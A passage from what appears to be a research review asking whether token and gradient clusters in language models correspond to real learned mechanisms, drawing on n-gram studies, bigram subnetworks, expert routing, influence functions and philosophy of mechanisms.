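Michaud and colleagues did not cluster gradients from an untrained network. Their method would not work on one unchanged, because it keeps only tokens with a loss below 0.1 and an untrained model has none. A fair comparison would take the 10,000 tokens that the trained Pythia-70M predicts well, compute their gradients in an untrained copy, and cluster those gradients. Clusters that appeared only in the trained model would be evidence of learning. The number sequences, whose next tokens vary, are a good candidate for such a cluster.

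A cluster that appears in both trained and untrained networks could still correspond to a learned mechanism. An untrained network might group line breaks in wrapped text, but a trained model computes where they belong, as Gurnee and colleagues showed by removing the model's character count. Even single-token features can matter in a trained model. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) removed such features from several models, layer by layer. In 178 of 208 cases, this significantly lowered the model's score for the feature's token. In late layers, part of this effect is nearly automatic, because a feature for a token can add directly to that token's score. Cho and colleagues found that removals in early layers instead worked by disrupting later layers.

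### How far short rules go

If surface clusters come from the text, simple statistics of the text should reproduce many of the model's predictions. Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, measured how many. An n-gram is a run of n tokens, and an n-gram rule predicts the next token by counting what followed the same run in the training text:

R(t) = (times the pattern was followed by t) / (times the pattern was followed by anything)

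Nguyen used 378 rules that covered up to seven tokens of context. A rule could keep each token, ignore it or replace it with a wildcard. For the context "the tired dog", a rule with a wildcard for "tired" would also count the tokens that followed "the brown dog" and "the furry dog". For each of the model's predictions, Nguyen chose the rule whose probabilities were closest to the model's, then checked whether the rule and the model ranked the same token first.

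| Rule | Agreement on TinyStories (160 million weights) | Agreement on Wikipedia (1.4 billion weights) |
|---|---|---|
| Best rule with 1 token of context | 30.0% | 24.3% |
| Best rule with up to 2 tokens | 44.8% | 39.2% |
| Best rule with up to 3 tokens | 54.3% | 48.8% |
| Best rule with up to 7 tokens | 78.0% | 65.0% |
| Longest run of up to 7 tokens found in the training text | 56.7% | 43.9% |

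With a different measure of closeness, the best figures rise to 79 and 68 per cent, but they depend heavily on choosing a rule after seeing the model's answer. The last row uses one procedure throughout, and its agreement is more than 20 points lower. Nguyen says that the rules describe the predictions but don't explain them, since nothing in the method determines in advance which rule will fit. A rule can also agree with the model on the top token and still give very different probabilities to other tokens. On Wikipedia, an average of 39 per cent of the probability would have to move between tokens for the best rule's probabilities to match the model's.

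Word-pair statistics account for much less than the headline figures suggest. Even in children's stories, predictions based only on the previous token match less than a third of the model's top choices.

Nguyen also trained five models on the same stories in different orders, and found that predictions that varied little between the models tended to be close to some n-gram rule. If all five gave the correct token a probability above 0.9, their predictions could differ by at most 0.1 on Nguyen's scale from 0 to 1. The low-loss filter used by Michaud and colleagues therefore probably favours the tokens that short rules describe best. A method that clusters only those tokens would find many local patterns even if the model used long contexts for other tokens.

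These results make it hard to treat a surface cluster as a discovery about the network when counting would have predicted the same tokens. They don't establish that the network works by counting, because a model can reach the same answer as a seven-token rule through a more complex computation. Some surface patterns, such as line breaks in wrapped text, can't be predicted by any such rule.

### Word-pair prediction inside trained models

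Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, looked for word-pair prediction in a model's weights. A bigram is a pair of neighbouring tokens, and a bigram prediction uses only the current token to predict the next. They froze a trained model and learned a mask that sets most of its weights to zero. They trained the mask to make the remaining network match bigram probabilities, with a penalty for keeping many weights. The mask left the embedding, unembedding and layer norms intact.

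Every model tested contained a subnetwork whose losses on individual tokens correlated above 0.95 with those of true bigram predictions. The correlation stopped improving once the subnetwork had about 10 million weights, whatever the size of the model. In Pythia-1B, a subnetwork with only 0.17 per cent of the weights outside the embeddings reached a correlation of 0.959. The largest share of these weights was in the first MLP layer.

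This search could find bigram behaviour in a network that had never learned it, because choosing which weights to keep is itself a kind of training. Chang and Bergen therefore repeated it on untrained models, with no penalty on the number of weights:

| Network searched | Pythia-160M | Pythia-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.964 | 0.987 |
| Untrained | 0.787 | 0.896 |
| Untrained, but with trained embeddings | 0.965 | 0.986 |

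When the embeddings were trained, bigram subnetworks found in layers with random weights were just as good as those found in trained layers. Finding one in a trained model is therefore weak evidence that its layers have learned word pairs.

Chang and Bergen found stronger evidence by removing the bigram subnetwork. When they set its weights to zero and kept the rest, the models' predictions became drastically worse, and the text they generated repeated a single frequent token. Removing a random set of weights with the same size and distribution over the layers had almost no effect. They also trained a second mask to preserve the full model's predictions with as few weights as possible. In Pythia-1B, this mask kept less than 1 per cent of the model but 38 per cent of the bigram subnetwork, an overlap about 15 times greater than chance.

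The trained models depend on a small subnetwork that, with the embeddings, is enough for word-pair prediction. Counting word pairs in the training text could not establish this, because it is a fact about how the models are organised. Removing the subnetwork damages more than word-pair prediction. In the full models, the first layer moves activations away from the vector for the current token and towards those for likely next tokens, and the subnetwork reproduces this step. Everything the later layers do probably depends on it.

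The result supports reading the word-pair patterns in skill clusters as something the model has learned, because it gives them a basis in the weights. But a single subnetwork handles all the pairs, so "States" after "United" and a comma after "however" may rely on many of the same weights, even though they would be two clusters, and two quanta in Michaud and colleagues' theory. Chang and Bergen did not test whether different pairs use different parts of the subnetwork. One way to find out would be to learn a separate mask for each cluster.

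Because the subnetwork's size is constant, it takes up a larger share of smaller models. Its 10 million weights would be about half of the roughly 19 million in Pythia-70M's attention and MLP layers, but just over 1 per cent of those in Pythia-1B. The best-known clusters come from Pythia-70M, where word-pair prediction may therefore take up an unusually large part of the network.

### Do the patterns fade in larger models?

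Nguyen tested models from 160 million to 1.4 billion weights and found little sign that surface patterns become less prominent in the predictions of larger models, as they should if they were mainly a weakness of small ones. As model size increased across this range, agreement with the best seven-token rule rose slightly, from 77.9 to 78.2 per cent on TinyStories and from 63.8 to 65.0 per cent on Wikipedia. Agreement with the best one-token rule fell slightly on both. The larger models seem to use somewhat longer patterns, but short rules describe their top choices about as often. Gordon and colleagues' clusters also persisted up to Pythia-1.4B.

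Features from sparse autoencoders appear to show a clearer change. Cho and colleagues counted single-token features in public autoencoders for three models and gave the total as a percentage of one layer's dictionary:

| Model | Weights | Single-token features |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 124 million | 1.48% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2 billion | 0.47% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 9 billion | 0.14% |

These low figures leave out many surface features, because a feature counted only if it responded to a whole word with a space before it. That condition excludes most brackets, line breaks and word fragments. Without it, the number in GPT-2 Small rises from 364 to 4,227. The comparison also has only three points, and GPT-2's autoencoders came from a different source.

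The training recipe for the autoencoder may matter more than the model's size. By the same test, the LlamaScope autoencoders had almost no single-token features in Llama-3.1-8B, 46 times fewer than in Gemma-2-9B. But the test relies on activation patterns, and converting the LlamaScope autoencoders had altered these. When Cho and colleagues compared the features' directions with the token embeddings instead, they found 2,872 single-token features across the model's 32 layers. A claim that single-token features disappear with scale has to hold for more than one family of autoencoders, and this one has not been shown to.

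The best-known evidence for a change with scale uses whole sequences. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, asked which training sequences contribute most to a model's response. In principle, they could answer by adding one sequence to the training data, retraining the model and measuring the change. An influence function estimates the result from gradients:

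influence of d on q ≈ g_qᵀ H⁻¹ g_d

Here g_q and g_d are the gradients for the response and the training sequence, and H describes the curvature of the training loss. Grosse and colleagues approximated H with EKFAC, which Gradient Atoms also uses, and used this approximation on models with up to 52 billion weights. They reported that the most influential sequences for small models tended to share wording with the response, whereas those for large models were more often related to it by theme.

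The formula compares gradients, so the finding suggests that clustering the gradients of a larger model might also produce more thematic groups. It doesn't show this for single tokens, because the training samples were whole sequences. Surprisingly, Grosse and colleagues also found that influence fell almost to zero when the key phrases came in the opposite order, so a sequence could express a closely related idea and have hardly any effect.

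Later work gives reasons to be cautious about influence functions. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, tested them on several tasks and found that they performed poorly in most settings. They attribute this to errors in approximating the curvature, uncertainty about whether fine-tuning had converged, and the definition of influence itself, since a change in a model's weights need not produce a matching change in behaviour. Rosser and Lee also tried to remove behaviours by filtering documents and failed. These results weaken claims that a particular document caused a response, but they leave open whether gradients resemble each other more by theme in larger models, which is what matters for clustering.

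Kim, Jung and colleagues found that gradients align by answer format rather than by task in models with up to 13 billion weights, so scale alone doesn't seem to make gradients align by task. They used short answers, while Grosse and colleagues used training sequences, so both findings can be right.

### Experts chosen by token or by meaning

Mixture-of-experts models divide tokens into groups as part of their normal operation. Some of their MLP layers consist of many alternative networks, called experts, and a small router, trained with the rest of the model, sends each token to a few of them. Because these groups do not come from a clustering algorithm chosen by a researcher, they provide a separate check on whether surface patterns come from the analysis.

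Early results suggested that routing follows surface patterns. According to *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models* (2025), Xue and colleagues found in 2024 that their OpenMoE models did not route tokens in any coherent pattern by topic, language or task. They did find experts that specialised in particular tokens, such as special characters or auxiliary verbs. The 2025 paper suggests that earlier models, with 8 to 32 experts, may have had too few for finer distinctions. DeepSeek-V3 has 256 experts that tokens can be routed to, plus one that every token uses.

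Context can change the routing in newer designs. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compares the word "bank" in "muddy river bank" and "The central bank". The two uses shared only 14.3 per cent of their experts at the first two routing steps and 33.3 per cent at the third. The paper concludes that routing is genuinely semantic. The example rules out routing by the current token alone, but the word just before "bank" would be enough to distinguish the two uses. The numbers of experts are also small. Two sets of four experts with one in common would give an overlap of one in seven, or 14.3 per cent.

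*The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) finds that how experts specialise depends on the layer and on whether one looks at their input or output. It studies OLMoE-1B-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, of which about 1 billion are active for each token. The router begins to sort tokens in the early layers and sorts them more strongly by meaning in the middle layers. In the late layers, experts become much more specialised in the tokens they promote. One kind, for example, closes brackets in LaTeX. Such an expert may receive tokens from texts on any subject, but it consistently raises the probability of the same few next tokens.

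The paper calls these "task experts", although their tasks are what people usually call surface patterns. They are the best sign from routing studies that such patterns partly reflect the model's own organisation. They also suggest why methods that depend on the next token find so many surface patterns. The later parts of the network seem to specialise by output, while sorting by meaning happens earlier.

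But a router that decides token by token has much the same limitation as a per-token clustering method. *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* (2026) describes a 2024 study by Fan and colleagues that compared routing by token with routing by sequence. Experts often specialised in shallow features of syntax when the router chose them for each token, but tended to specialise in subject matter when it chose them once for a whole sequence. This resembles the change from token-level to passage-level autoencoders, except that the routing unit affects what the model learns, not just how researchers describe it.

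Even a clear specialisation may contribute little to performance. *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models* cites several studies in which models with random routing did about as well as models with the usual learned routing. If a model can perform about as well without meaningful groups of tokens, its router's groups aren't necessarily the units in which it stores its skills. If an expert seems to close brackets, removing it and checking whether the model gets worse at brackets in particular would be a better test than reading the tokens it receives.

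## What the cases share, where they differ, and when a cluster is a unit of the model

The clustering experiments on ordinary text differ from each other in many ways at once, as their designs show side by side:

| Study | One sample | Model | Text | Signal | Groups per sample | What the groups mostly were |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michaud and colleagues | a well-predicted token | Pythia-70M | the Pile | gradient | one | predictions of one particular token |
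| Gordon and colleagues | any token | Pythia-14M | 13 parts of the Pile, in equal amounts | susceptibility | one or none | particular tokens, formatting, grammar |
| Kangaslahti and colleagues | any token | three layers, 40 million weights | Wikipedia | loss changes split by direction | up to one per direction | format and word classes |
| Dalvi and colleagues | an uncommon word | BERT | news | activation | one | names and word meanings |
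| Bhalla and colleagues | a token and its neighbour | Pythia-160M, Gemma 2 2B | the Pile | activation | several | subject matter in one part of the dictionary, syntax in the rest |
| Wang and colleagues, ordinary autoencoder | a token | Qwen3.5-9B-Base | the Pile | activation | several | 17% high-level |
| Wang and colleagues, Mean-Chunk | a passage | Qwen3.5-9B-Base | the Pile | average activation | several | 35% high-level |
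| Gradient Atoms | a document | Gemma-3 4B IT | instructions with answers | gradient | several | tasks and answer formats, among the 50 most coherent of 500 |

Surface patterns predominate in the first three studies, where the sample is a single token and the signal depends on which token comes next. But they also used the three smallest models in the table, and text that mostly lacks ready-made tasks, so the association alone doesn't show that the choice of sample and signal is the cause.

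Dalvi and colleagues used single-token samples and got mostly labels about meaning, so such samples aren't enough to produce surface clusters. Surface clusters can also form without a low-loss filter. Gordon and colleagues used none, and about two thirds of their clusters still have a single next token.

Researchers have varied a few choices while holding most others fixed. Wang and colleagues changed the sample from tokens to passages, Bhalla and colleagues changed the training objective, and Kangaslahti and colleagues split the loss into parts. These three changes each revealed less superficial patterns. Heap and colleagues replaced trained weights with random ones, which made little difference to average readability in the largest model.

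None of these studies varied the low-loss filter alone. An easy test would be to take the 780,000 tokens that Gordon and colleagues used, keep those with a loss below 0.1, and repeat the search. If the share of single-token clusters rose well above two thirds, the filter would explain part of what Michaud and colleagues saw. Clustering the same tokens by their activations would isolate the effect of using a signal that depends on the next token. Marks and colleagues used both activations and gradients on one model, but they also changed the number of samples and the algorithm.

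### Four readings of the surface clusters

Michaud and colleagues hold that a model's knowledge and skills come in discrete chunks. On that view, surface clusters make up much of the model, because a network with limited capacity should first learn the rules that are useful most often, even if they look trivial to a reader. Trained networks also contain evidence for this. Chang and Bergen found a small subnetwork for word pairs that the rest of the model depends on, and some late-layer experts specialise in closing brackets.

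The main difficulty with reading the clusters as the model's separate routines is that clusters share mechanisms. One subnetwork handles word pairs in general, the heads that count characters work on both prose and code, and a single cluster of "to" turned out to rely on two mechanisms. If the clusters were separate routines, their boundaries should match those between mechanisms much better. The method also had trouble grouping induction, which is probably the best candidate for a discrete skill.

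Bhalla and colleagues think it more plausible that the methods hide larger structure. As an illustration, they put a genetics question between passages from Newton's *Principia* and the Bhagavad Gita. The strongest features of their autoencoder stayed fairly steady within each passage and changed at the boundaries, while those of an existing design changed almost from token to token. The model and the text were the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the method.

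However, their method assumes that high-level features change slowly. Their formal account of language divides variables into those that stay nearly constant across a text and those that change from token to token, and it identifies meaning and intent with the first set. But the line width in wrapped text is constant and purely a matter of layout, while the meaning of the next word can change at every step. A method that looks for slow features can therefore recover subject matter without recovering everything that people would call deep. This reading also doesn't explain why Kim, Jung and colleagues found that the gradients of whole examples align by answer format when the task differs.

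A third reading attributes the clusters to frequent patterns in the text. Its best support comes from results that need no trained network. Chen and Murfet found several of the same patterns in the statistics of the Pile, and Nguyen's short counting rules matched most of a model's top predictions. Gordon and colleagues provide the theory behind this reading, but they think the clusters also reflect structure that the model has developed in response to patterns in the data.

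Two observations count against the view that the clusters reflect only patterns in the text. Early in training, a small model's responses to patterns such as induction and delimiters start weak and then grow quickly. The text has the same patterns throughout, so the growth must come from the model. Text frequencies also can't explain why removing Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal character count damages its line breaks and almost nothing else.

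The last reading is that no single grain is correct. Hennig says this about clusters in general, and the philosopher Carl Craver has made a related argument about mechanisms. The strongest support for this reading here is that two autoencoders with very different features reconstructed the same activations about equally well.

But if all divisions were equally good, it would be odd for some to recur. Gordon and colleagues point out that their cluster 465, which covers line breaks in text of limited width, matches one that Michaud and colleagues had found with gradients in a different model. It would be even odder for some divisions to give much cleaner results than others when researchers switch off parts of the network. So anyone who holds this reading needs to explain why some divisions work better than others for a given purpose.

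The readings are more compatible than they appear. Line breaking, for example, fits both the first and the third. They differ most on what would make a cluster the right unit, a question philosophers of science have studied in biology and neuroscience.

### A mechanism is always a mechanism of something

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) defines a mechanism for a phenomenon as parts whose organised activities and interactions are responsible for it, a minimal definition that many philosophers accept. Every mechanism is therefore the mechanism of some phenomenon, which the encyclopedia calls a consequential truism. The phenomenon determines the mechanism's boundaries, because a part belongs to the mechanism only if it is relevant to the phenomenon.

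In the example about the element with atomic number 13, what belongs to the mechanism depends on which phenomenon is being explained. If the phenomenon is that Claude breaks the line after "also called", the mechanism includes the model's knowledge that element 13 is aluminum, since a shorter word like "tin" would have fitted on the line. That knowledge is not part of the mechanism if the phenomenon is instead that Claude keeps track of its position in a line. The network is the same in both cases, and neither description is mistaken.

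Craver applied this point to natural kinds, the categories that science is supposed to discover rather than invent. In Richard Boyd's influential account, a kind such as a species is a cluster of properties that occur together because of some underlying mechanism. Similarly, in skill clustering, an algorithm finds samples with similar properties, and researchers infer that a shared mechanism made them similar. In *Mechanisms and natural kinds* (2009), Craver argues that convention unavoidably plays a part in deciding which mechanisms define kinds, when two mechanisms are of the same type, and where one ends and another begins.

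*Homeostatic Property Cluster Theory without Homeostatic Mechanisms* (Onishi and Serpico, 2021) divides Craver's challenge into separate problems, all of which have counterparts in language models. One problem is where to draw boundaries. The circuit that Mueller found for continuing number sequences included features for citations such as "[@12]". These features belong in the circuit if the phenomenon is predicting the next token in those texts, but not if it is counting upwards.

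Another problem is deciding how abstractly to describe a mechanism. The blog essay *In Response to Craver* (2016) explains that a very abstract description hides differences between mechanisms, and a very detailed one makes every mechanism its own kind. In the clusters from Pythia-14M, the exponent 2 is in one group, 3 is in another, and 4 to 7 are in a third. These could be described as three skills or as one skill of writing small exponents, depending largely on the cluster settings.

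Clusters and mechanisms also need not correspond one to one. Onishi and Serpico give examples from medicine: different causes can produce the same cluster of symptoms in HIV infection, while a single cause can produce different clusters in tertiary syphilis. Similarly, in language models, two mechanisms underlie the cluster of "to" before a verb, and Claude's counting heads may underlie separate clusters for prose and code.

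Craver, as quoted in *In Response to Craver*, concludes that there are "as many kinds as there are distinct and dissociable mechanistic entanglements". When these conflict, the choice between them depends on what people want to understand or do. But a cluster is not a unit for any purpose if no mechanism at any level of detail corresponds to it, which seems likely for the incoherent clusters in Pythia-70M. Onishi and Serpico note that a category can depend on a purpose and still be objective, but they warn against treating all such categories as equally natural merely because each tracks some causal feature.

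### Whether clustering avoids choosing a phenomenon

According to Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, researchers usually take a system apart by breaking a phenomenon down into smaller functions and then assigning each function to a part of the system. Which elements are relevant depends on the goals of whoever wants the explanation. Clustering seems to avoid this dependence, since the researcher never names a phenomenon.

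A small example suggests otherwise. Take three samples: a line break in wrapped prose, a line break in computer code, and a comma in wrapped prose. Let a and b be 1 if two samples share a next token or a kind of context, respectively, and 0 if they don't. Suppose the similarity between them is

s = θa + (1 − θ)b

The two line breaks have a similarity of θ, and the two prose samples have a similarity of 1 − θ. An algorithm that must make two clusters will pair the line breaks if θ is above one half and the prose samples if it is below. The value of θ therefore determines whether the phenomenon is breaking lines or writing wrapped prose, even though nobody has named a task.

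Real signals have no such adjustable weight, and gradients multiply the two kinds of similarity instead of adding them. Still, every signal weights the next token and the context in some way. The phenomenon also depends on the size of the sample, since it is a prediction at one position if the sample is a single token and something that lasts for the whole passage if the sample is a passage. Researchers who use clustering therefore still choose the phenomenon when they choose the sample and the similarity measure, but the choice is harder to notice.

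Clustering does free researchers from having to think of every phenomenon in advance. Kästner and Crook give an example from the image classifier InceptionV1. Chris Olah and colleagues sorted the neurons in its first five convolutional layers into families by what they responded to, such as lines, colour contrasts or curves. They then investigated how the network detects curves. The grouping had suggested the phenomenon, and further experiments tested whether the network has a mechanism for it. Researchers could use clusters of tokens in the same way, to suggest what to test.

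Neuroscientists have a similar debate about psychological categories. In *Cognitive Ontologies, Task Ontologies, and Explanation in Cognitive Neuroscience*, Burnston asks whether categories such as memory and attention correspond to distinct mechanisms in the brain, or whether scientists should revise or abandon them. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Poldrack and his collaborators proposed rebuilding the list of mental functions from data. A milder proposal is to keep the traditional categories that brain imaging can reliably tell apart.

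The neuroscientists' difficulty is partly circular. Francken, Slors and Craver (2022), in *Cognitive ontology and the search for neural mechanisms*, describe a "cycle of kinds". To find out whether two tasks use the same mental capacity, researchers often check whether they use the same neural mechanism. But to tell whether two mechanisms are the same, they need to know which differences matter and where each mechanism ends. Francken and colleagues expect progress to come from repeatedly revising the lists of capacities and mechanisms. The same approach could work for language models, with researchers using clusters to correct the names of tasks and experiments on tasks to correct the clusters.

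### Five tests for a unit

Five kinds of outside evidence can help show that a cluster is a unit of the model, but each can mislead in its own way.

Agreement between methods is useful only if the methods have different biases. Gordon and colleagues point out that clustering by gradients and clustering by susceptibilities would be formally related if the loss had no flat directions in weight space. Both signals also depend on the next token. A match between them is therefore weaker evidence than a match between either one and a study of activations. About half of the clusters from Pythia-14M matched an autoencoder feature, but Gordon and colleagues caution against reading too much into this rate. Several features can be active at one token, while the clustering puts each token in at most one group, so it could miss a real pattern because it put the token in another pattern's group.

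An intervention asks more of a cluster. Removing the supposed mechanism should hurt the cluster's tokens more than it hurts comparable tokens elsewhere:

selectivity = (average rise in loss on the cluster) − (average rise in loss on the comparison tokens)

The result of the test depends heavily on the comparison tokens. For a cluster of line breaks in wrapped prose, they should include other kinds of line breaks. Otherwise, anything that affects line breaks in general will pass. Some philosophers also require that a part have properties one could study outside the mechanism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests this condition may be too strong for some mechanisms in biochemistry, and it may be too strong for language models too. A failed intervention is weak evidence that a cluster is not a unit of the model, because another component may take over when the first is removed.

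Requiring that a cluster be absent from untrained networks is too strict, because a cluster that appears in one may still have a learned mechanism in the trained model. A better requirement is that the model's response to the pattern, and the effect of intervening on it, appear during training. Gordon and colleagues cite evidence of this kind, that responses grow during training, but it covers broad types of pattern rather than each of their 510 clusters.

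A pattern that recurs across models isn't an accident of a single training run. But all the Pythia models were trained on the Pile, so a pattern they all share may come entirely from that text. Comparing models trained on different text is a better test. Gordon and colleagues also see a resemblance between their clusters and the features that Bricken and colleagues extracted in 2023 from a one-layer model, including a similar network of features for HTML. This resemblance is evidence that the patterns are real. It also suggests that many of them need very little computation, since a one-layer model can do so little.

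Prediction of new behaviour is the hardest test to pass by luck. Kästner and Crook borrow the philosopher Deborah Mayo's idea of a severe test, which a hypothesis would probably fail if it were false. Olah and colleagues' account of curve detection faced such a test. The part of InceptionV1 that detects curves has about 50,000 weights. One of the team used the account to set the weights of a new network by hand, and it responded to images much as the original did. The team also used artificial images to rule out that the neurons merely recognised particular curved objects.

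Few token clusters have been tested as severely. A better test than reading more snippets from the same cluster would be to use the label to write new texts, then check whether the model treats them as the label implies. Some of these texts would have the same next token for a different reason, and others would have a different token for the same reason. More snippets from the cluster are weak evidence for the label because the clustering algorithm grouped them for their similarity.

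Selective intervention and successful prediction deserve the most weight among these tests. The other three mainly help rule out results that are specific to one method, architecture or model.

### Line breaks, "United States" and refusal

The table applies the tests to a surface pattern that needs several steps, a fixed phrase, and a behaviour that people name. For refusal, the evidence comes only from document gradients and from filtering training data:

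| Test | Line breaks in wrapped text | "States" after "United" | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between methods | gradients, susceptibilities and activations | susceptibilities and text statistics | gradient atoms, for unclear input only |
| Selective intervention | yes, in Claude 3.5 Haiku | untested for this phrase | steering works, selectivity unclear |
| Depends on training | very probably | yes for the prediction, unclear for the grouping | yes |
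| Recurs across models | several families store the count | probably, in larger Pythia models | the behaviour does, the mechanism is unclear |
| Predicts new behaviour | yes | untested | untested |

Of these cases, line breaking does best. The string "@@", which disrupts Claude's line breaks, also disrupts its comparison of two lines, a different task with no line break to predict. This result is a successful prediction, but it also shows that the cluster's label is slightly too narrow, because the tests support a mechanism for tracking position in a line, and predicting line breaks is only one of its uses.

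The comparison with untrained networks is the weakest part of the case, because Gurnee and colleagues traced only a trained model. T-Tech's comparison of GPT-2 with Pythia helps a little, because it suggests that the ability depends on formatted text in the training data. A stricter check would be to measure the character count in checkpoints from early training and test whether removing it starts to affect line breaks at the point when they improve.

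"States" after "United" forms two clusters in Pythia-14M, and the model has almost certainly learned the phrase, but it is unclear whether the phrase has its own mechanism. Removing the bigram subnetwork can't show this, because the damage isn't limited to that phrase. The phrase may be better described as an entry in a shared lookup table than as a separate unit. A researcher would want to locate the entry to edit it, but the table is the more useful unit for explaining how the model predicts word pairs.

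If the model relies on a fixed bigram for "United States", "United" should raise the probability of "States" by about the same amount in an article about airlines as in one about presidents, which can be tested. A large difference would mean that the prediction uses more of the context than the label suggests. Two other clusters contain the full stops in "U.S.", and if the model had a unit for the country rather than the phrase, they should be grouped with "States". Their separation is only weak evidence against such a unit, because susceptibilities depend on the next token and would tend to separate a full stop from a word anyway.

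Refusal is almost the reverse case. People recognise it immediately, and Rosser and Lee's experiments link it to particular training data more clearly than they do the other behaviours studied. The token clusters from Pythia could hardly have included refusal, because those models were not trained as assistants.

The evidence for a single mechanism is much weaker. Steering with a gradient atom stopped systematic refusal, but may have done so simply by disrupting the model, and both refusal atoms cover only missing or unclear input. A model may produce similar sentences when it asks for a missing attachment and when it declines to help with a poison, but for unrelated reasons.

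How to group refusals depends partly on purpose, as Craver describes. Someone who wants fewer unhelpful replies may reasonably group all refusals together, whereas someone studying safety needs to separate them by their reasons. An experiment could still show that one grouping is better supported. If removing the atom for unclear input left refusals of harmful requests intact, and removing a mechanism for harmful requests left other refusals intact, grouping them all together would hide a real difference in the model.

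### A task as a combination of small units

Line breaking and continuing a numbered list both turned out to combine several smaller operations. A model may therefore consist largely of small units while human-named tasks are also real, because a task can be a way of using those units together. Translation, for example, would use a vocabulary for each language, rules of agreement and ordinary punctuation, and most of these would also be used for other texts.

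The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws a distinction that makes this idea testable. The properties of an aggregate are simple sums of the properties of its parts, whereas the parts of a mechanism interact to do something that none of them can do alone. Let d be the fall in the score of the correct token when a researcher removes a component. For two components A and B, define

I = d(A and B) − d(A) − d(B)

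If A and B contribute independently to the score, I is zero. Suppose instead that the model needs induction to find the "3" in a list and succession to turn it into "4", and that removing either one lowers the score of "4" by 3 points. Removing both would then lower it by about 3 points too, since one missing step is enough to break the chain, and I would be about −3. If either component could do the whole job, removing one would cost nothing and removing both would cost 3, so I would be +3. (These numbers are only an illustration.)

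When I is close to zero for all the components of a task, describing the task adds little to a list of its parts. A large negative or positive value means that the list omits how the parts work together or stand in for each other. A per-token clustering cannot supply this information, because it groups similar predictions without showing how components combine within a prediction.

In tasks that extend over many tokens, such as translation, something in the model may also keep the task going from one sentence to the next by making the right small units more active. The slow features that Luo and colleagues found are candidates for this role, although their experiments tested whether a model could detect hidden instructions, not whether slow features coordinate a task. Removing such a coordinating mechanism should make the model continue in the wrong language while its commas and word endings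 remain correct. If no such mechanism exists, the model should lose the ability to translate piece by piece as researchers remove the smaller units.
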